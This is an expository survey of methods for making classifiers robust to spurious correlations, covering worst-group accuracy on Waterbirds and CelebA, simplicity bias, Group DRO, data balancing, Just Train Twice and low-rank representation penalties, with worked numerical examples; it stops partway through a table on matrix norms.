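# Out-of-distribution robustness from downstream information: group labels, low-rank penalties and diversification on test data

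## Spurious features, groups and the kinds of downstream information

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. Practitioners usually test it on held-out examples from the same distribution as the training data. A classifier can pass that test and still fail when the distribution changes, for example when a hospital runs a diagnostic model on images from scanners that were not represented in its training data. Out-of-distribution robustness means staying accurate under such a change. Some methods aim to improve it using downstream information, which is any information the learner receives about the distribution where the classifier will be used, beyond the ordinary labelled training set. This includes annotations that mark subpopulations, unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, and a few labelled inputs from it.

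The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background predicts the label almost as well as the bird does. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the label.

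The training images here are source data, and the images from the shifted distribution are target data. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the source data but not reliably in the target data. The shape of the bird is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label holds in both. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, instead define a spurious feature as one that predicts the label without being causally related to it, and they call the others core features. This causal definition and the one based on stability usually pick out the same features. They differ when a feature has no causal relation to the label but remains correlated with it in the target data, in which case the feature does not harm accuracy.

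### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group is a subpopulation, defined in most benchmarks by one combination of label and spurious attribute. Waterbirds has two labels and two backgrounds, which give four groups, and an image's group label identifies which group it belongs to. The 4,795 training images are divided among the groups as follows.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
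| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The counts come from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which prints them with "water" and "land" swapped throughout. Sagawa and colleagues report that the smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land, which shows how the counts should be labeled.

A classifier that used only the background would label 4,555 of these images correctly, or 95%, and would get every image in the two small groups wrong. Ordinary training does little to discourage such a rule. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the source data,

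$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in this average.

Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The corresponding loss is $\max_g \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. Accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of the groups but not in the distribution within each group. The bound does not cover groups that nobody listed, such as gulls over a car park.

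Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to fine-tune a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, on Waterbirds. Average test accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, was 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly even in their worst group, so they had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. These baselines vary between papers. Izmailov and colleagues, also using a ResNet-50, obtained 68.8% for ERM in the worst group of Waterbirds, so a gain of a few points over another paper's baseline means little.

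### Simplicity bias

Imbalance alone does not explain why trained networks prefer backgrounds. They also tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore others, which is known as simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the minimum number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the two classes lie on opposite sides of a number line, and four if they alternate in five bands along it.

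Shah and colleagues then built image data in the same way. Each MNIST-CIFAR image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit zero with an automobile and the other pairs the digit one with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. There are 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. To see which half a network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image, which broke its link to the label, and compared the network's scores before and after.

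Four architectures (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) gave the same result. Randomising the digit shuffled the scores across the two classes, while randomising the photograph left them essentially unchanged. GoogLeNet could learn the photographs, reaching 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone. Networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less predictive. In a synthetic dataset with one simple feature that was 95% predictive and many complex features that were each fully predictive, small networks used only the simple one and lost about five points of accuracy on test data from the training distribution. The bias remained in ensembles of independently trained networks and under adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs with small perturbations chosen to cause errors.

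*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) explains the mechanism intuitively. Gradient descent changes a network in proportion to its remaining errors, so examples that the network already classifies well produce very small gradients. Once it can identify every cow in the training set by the grass, there is almost no gradient left for learning the shape of a cow. On this account, longer training should not help. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that, for stacked digits and photographs, accuracy on shifted data indeed did not rise in the later stages of training.

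It is less certain how far the extreme form of simplicity bias extends to natural images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because the field lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real spurious features are the simple ones, which is plausible for backgrounds and textures. The Waterbirds figures suggest a milder bias, since a network wholly insensitive to the bird would score near zero in the worst group, not 60%. Izmailov and colleagues also found that ERM networks encode the core features of natural benchmarks rather well, even where the final classifier gives them too little weight.

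### Underspecification and the set of near-optimal functions

Behind these failures lies a property of the data. Source data are underspecified when several functions fit them equally well but disagree on target data. Lee and colleagues make this precise. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the learner can represent and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the risk of $f$, meaning its expected loss under the distribution $p$. The $\varepsilon$-optimal set is

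$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F}\mid \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

With $p$ as the source distribution and $\varepsilon$ small, the set contains every function that generalises well by the ordinary standard.

The running example has cows on grass and camels on sand. One function classifies by the animal and another by the background. Both have zero risk on the source distribution, so both belong to $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ even at $\varepsilon=0$. Given a cow in the desert, the animal classifier outputs "cow" and the background classifier outputs "camel".

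The agreement on source data holds beyond this example. If risk is the error rate, two members of $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ can disagree on at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of source inputs, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. The bound does not constrain them on inputs that have no weight under the source distribution, such as a cow in the desert. One labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right there, but a held-out validation set from the source distribution contains no such inputs, however large it is.

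Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, give the example of birds against blue skies. If shape and background predict the training labels equally well, the data give no reason to prefer one over the other. The same problem can have more serious consequences in medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier that detects drains can score well on such a dataset and then miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated and so most need the diagnosis.

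Waterbirds is an easier problem than the cows and camels. The background rule errs on 5% of the source distribution, so it is not in $\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.05, and the training set contains 240 images that contradict it. A method can find these images and give them more weight. Under complete correlation, the spurious feature predicts every source label, so there are no such images.

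### The benchmarks

In **CelebA**, the task is to predict whether the person in a photograph has blond hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, the smallest group. About 94% of the blond people are women, which implies roughly 22,000 blond women. The group of blond men is much larger than any minority group in Waterbirds, but it makes up a smaller share of its training set, 0.9% compared with 1.2% for the smallest Waterbirds group.

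**CivilComments** is a text benchmark for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Izmailov and colleagues use a coarse version with one yes-or-no attribute, which records whether the comment mentions any of eight categories (male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim or another religion). Such mentions correlate with the toxic label, so a model that relies on the correlation will tend to flag harmless comments that name one of these identities. The attribute and the label together define four groups.

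**Camelyon17** consists of small image patches from lymph-node tissue, and the task is to separate tumour from normal tissue at a hospital absent from the source data. Lee and colleagues report 455,954 labelled patches and 600,030 unlabelled ones. The dataset has no single named spurious attribute. Staining, equipment and patients can all differ between hospitals, and researchers report plain accuracy at the new hospital instead of worst-group accuracy.

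**MNIST-CIFAR** tests robustness when the target data pair digits and photographs at random. If the photograph determines the label, a classifier that uses only the digit scores 50% on these data. Lee and colleagues vary the difficulty with a mix ratio $r$. At $r=0$ the digit and photograph always match in the source data, and at $r=1$ the source data have the same distribution as the target data. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extends the dataset to ten classes by pairing class $k$ of MNIST with class $k$ of CIFAR.

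Lee and colleagues also made variants with complete correlation (suffix CC) by deleting the minority groups from the source data and leaving the target data unchanged. Waterbirds-CC keeps only the 4,555 source images whose background matches the bird. CelebA-CC replaces hair colour and gender with four other pairs of attributes, one of which has an open mouth as the label and lipstick as the spurious attribute. In MultiNLI-CC, a language task, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "never" are the spurious attribute. ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 7.0% on Waterbirds-CC, where random guessing gives 50%. Real datasets with no counterexamples are probably rare, but these artificial variants help distinguish methods that rely on rare source examples from those that can work without them.

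### What the learner can receive

The most demanding kind of downstream information is a group label on every training example. Sagawa and colleagues use these labels in group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. This requires knowing before training which attribute is spurious and annotating the whole training set with it.

Some methods require less, needing group labels only on validation data. One is last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced as Deep Feature Reweighting and Izmailov and colleagues use throughout their study. It keeps the features of an ERM network fixed and refits only the final linear classifier, using a held-out sample with the same number of examples from each group.

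A learner can use target data without any group labels. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, does this in two steps. The first, diversification, trains several predictors that all fit the source data but behave differently on unlabelled target inputs. The second, disambiguation, picks the predictor that is most accurate on a few labelled target examples (16 by default). Teney and colleagues diversify on source data alone and use outside information, such as a small labelled sample from the shifted distribution, only to choose among the trained models.

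Some training objectives need only the source data. *Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) penalises the last-layer representation, the feature vector that a network computes just before its final linear classifier. One of its two penalties is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which pushes the matrix towards low rank. The penalties can also be combined with group DRO, which requires group labels. Yunis trains networks in sequence on the same source data and prevents each from using the main weight directions of its predecessors.

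| Downstream information | What the learner receives | Method family |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels on training data | Input, label and group for every source example | Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group (Sagawa and colleagues) |
| Group labels on validation data only | A held-out sample with group labels | Last-layer retraining refits the final classifier on balanced groups (Izmailov and colleagues) |
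| A few labelled target examples | Labels for a handful of target inputs, without groups | Disambiguation selects one of several diverse predictors (Lee and colleagues; Teney and colleagues) |
| Unlabelled target inputs | Inputs from the shifted distribution, without labels | Diversification trains predictors to differ on those inputs (Lee and colleagues) |
| None | Source data only | Low-rank penalties restrict the representation (Wen and colleagues); successive training rounds force new features (Yunis) |

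The rows are ordered roughly by how much work the information takes to obtain. Labelling sixteen target examples takes a few minutes, far less than annotating the backgrounds of thousands of photographs, but it requires access to the setting where the model will be used, and Yunis objects that the test distribution may not be known in advance. Group labels instead require knowing which correlation will break.

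Model selection, the choice of hyperparameters and stopping point by a score on held-out data, can also bring in information that the training objective does not use. Lee and colleagues note that existing methods for subpopulation shift typically tune their hyperparameters with group labels, even when they train without them. The Waterbirds validation set is unusual because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced its backgrounds. They warn that in a typical application the validation set would come from a random split of the training data and share its skew. A method tuned by worst-group accuracy on the balanced set belongs at least in the second row of the table, even if its training objective uses no group labels.

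## Training objectives that use group labels

With group labels, a training objective can give the 56 waterbirds on land a quarter of the total weight in the loss instead of 1.2%. Training can use the labels to weight each example's loss, discard examples from large groups, or penalize differences between groups. The model doesn't need group labels at test time.

### Upweighting and subsampling

Upweighting multiplies the loss of each example by the inverse of its group's share of the training set:

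$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the fraction of training examples in group $g$. On Waterbirds the weight is about 86 for a waterbird on land and 1.4 for a landbird on land. These weights cancel the group sizes, so the objective equals the sum of the four average group losses. Sagawa and colleagues obtain the same effect through sampling, by drawing training examples from every group with equal probability.

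Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest, then trains as usual. This leaves 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA.

Both methods set the balance between groups before training starts. Losses can still differ between equally weighted groups, because some groups are harder to fit than others.

### Group DRO

Group DRO adjusts the weights during training. It belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, a family of methods that minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set, the uncertainty set. In Group DRO this set contains every mixture of the groups, and the objective is

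$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\;\sum_{g}q_g\,R_g(\theta),$$

where $R_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss in group $g$ and $\Delta_m$ is the set of non-negative weights on the $m$ groups that sum to one. For fixed $\theta$ the sum is linear in $q$, so putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss attains the maximum. The objective is therefore the worst-group loss.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had shown why the uncertainty set needs group structure. A common uncertainty set was every distribution within a fixed divergence of the training distribution, which is equivalent to letting an adversary reweight individual examples within a budget. Hu and colleagues proved that, for classification error, the resulting worst-case risk ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, as long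 as the worst-case risk is below one.

Under the 0-1 loss, every misclassified example has the same loss, so the adversary gains equally from upweighting any of them. If it can raise the weight of any example up to fivefold, a classifier with 4% error has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 6% error has 30%, regardless of which groups contain the errors. Minimising the worst case therefore selects the classifier with the lowest ordinary error, which may well be the one that uses the background. Training with a smooth loss such as the logistic loss does not avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues showed that in binary classification every stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

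Their remedy was to give all examples in a group the same weight, so that the adversary can change only the proportions of the groups. The user has to choose the groups based on knowledge of the likely shift. On Adult, a standard tabular dataset, with the two classes as groups, the worst-case error over such shifts was 30.4% for both ERM and example-level reweighting, and 19.1% for group-level reweighting. The ordinary error rose from 15.3% under ERM to 18.7% under group-level reweighting.

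Sagawa and colleagues brought this idea to deep networks with an algorithm that alternates between updating the group weights and updating the network. With $L_g$ for the average loss of group $g$ in the current batch, one step is

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\exp(\eta_q L_g)}{\sum_{h}q_{h}\exp(\eta_q L_{h})},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\sum_g q_g\nabla_\theta L_g.$$

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the network change. The table shows one update of the weights with invented losses. All four weights start at 0.25, and $\eta_q$ is 0.5 to make the effect visible.

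| Group | Loss $L_g$ | $\exp(0.5\,L_g)$ | New weight $q_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 1.105 | 0.169 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 2.718 | 0.417 |
| Landbird on water | 1.0 | 1.649 | 0.253 |
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.051 | 0.161 |

The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss $0.169L_1+0.417L_2+0.253L_3+0.161L_4$, with the groups in the order of the table. Waterbirds on land get 42% of the weight in this step, compared with 25% under upweighting and 1.2% under ERM. If the losses were the same in the next step, this group's weight would rise to 59%. Its weight would shrink once its loss fell below that of the other groups.

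An earlier algorithm picked the single worst group at each iteration, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They proved that the gradual update converges when the loss is convex, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The extra computation adds less than 5% to training time.

For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always gives the same solution as the worst-case objective, although finding these weights requires solving the robust problem first. This equivalence can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues give a two-example case where the robust solution has a worst loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.0. In their experiments, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, compared with 88.0% and 83.3% for upweighting.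 The difference was larger on the full three-label MultiNLI task (contradiction, entailment or neither), where worst-group accuracy was 77.7% for Group DRO, 64.8% for upweighting and 66.4% for ERM. Upweighting appeared to overemphasise the rarest group at the expense of the others.

### Networks that fit every training example

Those scores depend on limiting how closely the network fits its training data. If the loss is near zero on every training example, it is near zero in every group, and minimising the worst-group loss no longer leads to a different solution from minimising the average loss. With standard regularisation, Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% in the worst group of CelebA, and 65.7% and 66.4% respectively on MultiNLI. They describe this as no improvement, although on Waterbirds the score rose from 60.0% with ERM to 76.9% with Group DRO. The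 course of training may therefore matter somewhat even when both networks end up fitting nearly all the training data.

For upweighting, a result about linear models makes the problem exact. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, consider logistic regression on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. As regularisation goes to zero, the solution approaches the max-margin classifier

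$$\arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_i\; y_i\,(w\cdot x_i).$$

The group weights do not appear in this formula, so weighted and unweighted training end at the same classifier.

This classifier can still rely on the spurious feature. The max-margin solution has the smallest norm of all linear models that separate the data with a fixed margin, and memorising individual examples increases the norm. Suppose that a rule using the shape of the bird is wrong on 10% of the images in every Waterbirds group. To fit all 4,795 images, a model that uses the background has to memorise 240 exceptions, while a model that uses the shape has to memorise about 480, so the background model has the smaller norm. After subsampling to 224 images, the background model has to memorise 112 exceptions and the shape model about 22, so the shape model now has the smaller norm.

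Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a linear model that can use many noise features to memorise training examples. When the minority groups make up less than one example in 2,000 and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. In a comparable case without the noise features, the error stays below one quarter. The benchmarks are far less imbalanced, but the experiments show the same pattern. On CelebA with upweighting, the worst-group test error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and rose above 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training example. A wide network trained on the subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

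*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) also proves that balancing helps max-margin classifiers when the features have heavy tails. A large group then contains more extreme points than a small one, and a max-margin boundary depends on extreme points.

Group DRO needs strong regularisation. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty on the network's parameters from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO rose to 84.6% and 86.7% respectively, while that of ERM fell to 21.3% and 37.8%. A network under such a penalty cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which errors remain. In its worst Waterbirds group, the regularised ERM network classified only 35.7% of the training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Stopping training early had a similar effect and also worked on MultiNLI,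 where a stronger L2 penalty did not help.

Small groups still generalise worse than large ones under these restrictions. In the regularised Waterbirds model, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. With this adjustment, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

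### Penalties on differences between groups

Group labels also make it possible to penalise a model for treating groups differently. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise the variance of the risks:

$$\sum_{g=1}^{m}R_g(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big),$$

where $R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their groups are training domains, datasets that differ in how they arose. In their coloured-digit task, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, but to different degrees. A classifier that uses colour has a different risk in each domain, and a strong enough penalty rules it out. A classifier that uses shape has about the same risk in both.

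Unlike Group DRO, the variance penalty can make training raise the loss on the easiest groups. With the invented losses from the worked update and $\beta=4$, the gradient of this objective weights the four groups by −0.25, 3.35, 1.35 and −0.45, and the two negative weights fall on the easiest groups. Krueger and colleagues argue that raising the loss on some groups is sometimes necessary. In the coloured-digit task, the penalty that minimised the worst risk over the training domains still left the classifier partly dependent on colour. A stronger penalty raised the training risks but gave more consistent results across domains with other colour correlations.

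The two approaches are nevertheless closely related. Hu and colleagues show that, for limited changes in group proportions under one common divergence, the worst-case risk equals

$$R(\theta)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_{g}p_g\big(R_g(\theta)-R(\theta)\big)^2},$$

where $R$ is the ordinary risk, $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ and $\delta$ limits the size of the shift. The second term is a multiple of the standard deviation of the group risks. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argue that the variance penalty of Krueger and colleagues lacked theoretical support, and they propose a slightly different penalty with a rule for tuning its strength.

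Equal risks are not always desirable. If one group has noisier labels than the others, the noise limits how low its risk can go, and the penalty pushes the model towards equally poor predictions for every group. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The penalty also vanishes when the network fits every training example, because all the risks are then zero.

Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, compare predictions instead of risks. They divide the training set into a majority, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and a minority, where it does not. In general form, an objective that matches predictions within each class is

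$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\lambda\sum_{c}D\big(\bar p_{c,\mathrm{maj}},\,\bar p_{c,\mathrm{min}}\big).$$

Here $\bar p_{c,\mathrm{maj}}$ is the average predicted distribution over classes for majority examples of class $c$, $\bar p_{c,\mathrm{min}}$ is the same average for minority examples, $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A classifier that uses the background assigns a high probability of "waterbird" to waterbirds on water and a low one to waterbirds on land, so its penalty is large. Comparing whole distributions also detects differences that comparing risks can miss. For example, a digit classifier might have the same loss on threes in both groups but confuse them with eights in one group and with fives in the other. Since the penalty compares averages, predictions for individual images can still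 differ.

### How much Group DRO adds to balancing

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether the more elaborate objectives outperform simple data balancing. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and dataset, ran each setting five times and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, in per cent.

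| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Upweighting (by sampling) | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead in the average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and Group DRO and upweighting both average 81.3%, but Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the three methods. Subsampling was also about seven times faster than Group DRO. In this comparison, ERM scores far higher on Waterbirds than the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported under standard training, which suggests that tuning on group-labelled validation data accounts for much of the improvement.

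Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI differs because its spurious feature is rare. Negation words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling to six equal groups would remove this minor correlation but keep only 9,126 of roughly 206,000 pairs. Group DRO can give more weight to a difficult group without discarding the other data.

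The methods differed more under weak regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak parameter penalties and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for Group DRO, 12 for upweighting and 1.5 for subsampling, which agrees with the max-margin argument. They also point out that upweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. Balanced sampling draws the few minority examples repeatedly, so after a short run the network has trained on all of them but only some of the majority examples.

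Subsampling is therefore the sensible first choice when the spurious feature is common and the groups are known. The results also raise doubts about the benchmarks. If training on 224 bird photographs is enough to match the best methods, either the task is easy for a pretrained network or the other methods make poor use of the remaining 4,571.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) helps to explain why these methods tend to reduce average accuracy. It studies ERM and measures reliance on a spurious feature by a covariance between the label and the model's output. It proves a trade-off between this covariance and the test loss on the training distribution, so using the spurious feature can improve performance on that distribution. Some of the drop in average accuracy then comes from removing a useful predictor, and better optimisation would not necessarily reverse it.

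### Noisy, partial and inferred group labels

Annotators may not know the exact spurious attribute, or may have time to label only part of the data. Sagawa and colleagues tested the first case on CelebA by replacing the gender label with one for whether the person wears lipstick. They also added four attributes that were not spurious (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). The five attributes and the hair-colour label define 64 groups. Group DRO over these groups reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a close proxy for gender in this dataset, so the experiment is weak evidence about labels that are wrong at random or that miss the spurious attribute.

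When only a small set of examples has group labels, a model trained on that set can predict the missing labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes one such method, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which trains one model on the labelled examples to predict groups and then trains a second model with Group DRO.

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Just Train Twice*, needs no group labels in the training set. It treats the mistakes of a first model as a substitute for the minority groups:

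1. Train a network with ERM for a small number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies in an error set $E$.
3. Train a new network with each example in $E$ repeated $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$ times, which minimises, up to a constant factor,

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

If the first network used only the background, $E$ would contain exactly the 240 Waterbirds images whose background does not match the bird. With $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}=20$, they would count as 4,800 images, slightly more than the other 4,555. In practice, the first network also makes mistakes for other reasons, and mislabelled examples also tend to end up in $E$. If the network trains for too long, it fits every training example and $E$ is empty. It is therefore important to choose $T$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$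 well, and JTT may use a small group-labelled validation set for this.

In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT averaged 74.1% over the four benchmarks, barely above the 73.5% of ERM. It gained 6.5 points on CivilComments but scored lower than ERM on CelebA, where its results varied widely between runs. Class balancing, which samples the classes equally often and also needs no group labels in training, averaged 76.2%. An improvement is plausible on CelebA and Waterbirds because the smallest group in each belongs to the rarer class. In CelebA, for example, giving more weight to all blond people also gives more weight to blond men. Class balancing would not help in the same way if the rare group belonged to the common class.

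Ahmed and colleagues use an existing method to infer a majority and a minority group in the training set, based on the feature a network has come to rely on, and then apply penalties across the two groups. On three synthetic datasets, this improved accuracy when objects appeared with backgrounds typical of other classes. They still found improvements over ERM when they had no shifted data for validation. Like JTT, the approach depends on a first network that uses the spurious feature strongly enough to reveal which examples contradict it.

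### Groups with no training examples

None of these objectives can provide evidence about a group that is absent from the source data. Upweighting has no examples to weight, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave an empty training set. Group DRO can take the maximum loss only over groups that have examples. When label and background are completely correlated in Waterbirds, only two groups remain, and a classifier that uses the background has zero loss on both. The variance of its risks is then also zero, and JTT has no misclassified examples to upweight.

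If even one group is missing from the training set, equalising the losses of the observed groups does not ensure that a network will classify the missing group correctly. Suppose the training set contains landbirds on both backgrounds but waterbirds only on water. A network could learn to output "landbird" whenever the background is land and to use the bird's features only when the background is water. This rule classifies all three observed groups correctly but misclassifies every waterbird on land.

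*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses the case with two observed and two unseen groups in a model where each group's features follow a Gaussian distribution. Let $\Delta_{\mathrm{core}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}$ be the directions in which the core and spurious attributes shift the features, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the noise, and $\beta^*$ the weights of the ERM classifier. Then

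$$\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}^{\top}\beta^*\;\propto\;\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}+\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_{\mathrm{core}}.$$

The first term is positive whenever the spurious attribute affects the features. Unless the second term is negative and large enough to cancel the first, the classifier uses the spurious direction and the unseen groups have the highest error.

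Having some minority examples is not always enough either, because they have to contradict the spurious rule. Ahmed and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that 80% of the examples of each digit had a colour typical of that digit. In the first version of the dataset, the other 20% had colours that were not typical of any digit. In the second, they had the typical colours of other digits. When tested on digits in the typical colours of other digits, the network trained on the first version was 38.7% accurate and the network trained on the second was 97.6% accurate, although both were about 99% accurate on the training distribution. In the first version, a typical colour always identified its digit, so training did not penalise the network for relying on colour.

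## Low-rank penalties on the last-layer representation

A penalty on a network's features can be applied without group labels. Izmailov and colleagues found that ERM networks already encode core features rather well, so training could try to keep spurious features out of the representation that the classifier receives.

Wen and colleagues do this with Elastic Representation (ElRep). The network's output is $W^{\top}\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the last-layer representation of the input $x$ and $W$ holds the weights of the final linear classifier. The representations of a batch of training examples form the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and ElRep minimises

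$$\mathcal{L}(W,\Phi)+\lambda_1\|\Phi\|_*+\lambda_2\|\Phi\|_F^2.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ can be the average loss of ERM or another objective, such as the worst-group loss of Group DRO. The nuclear norm $\|\Phi\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $\Phi$, and the squared Frobenius norm $\|\Phi\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. Both penalties apply to the features, not to the classifier's weights. The design follows the elastic net, a regression method that penalizes both the absolute values of the coefficients ($\ell_1$) and their squares ($\ell_2$).

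### The two norms in a small example

Consider a batch with one image from each Waterbirds group and a representation with two features. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for land:

$$\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\-1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns are orthogonal and each has length 2, so both singular values are 2. The table shows how the norms change as the background column shrinks.

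| Entries in the background column | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Squared Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 2, 2 | 4 | 8 |
| ±0.5 | 2, 1 | 3 | 5 |
| ±0.1 | 2, 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.04 |
| 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | 4 |

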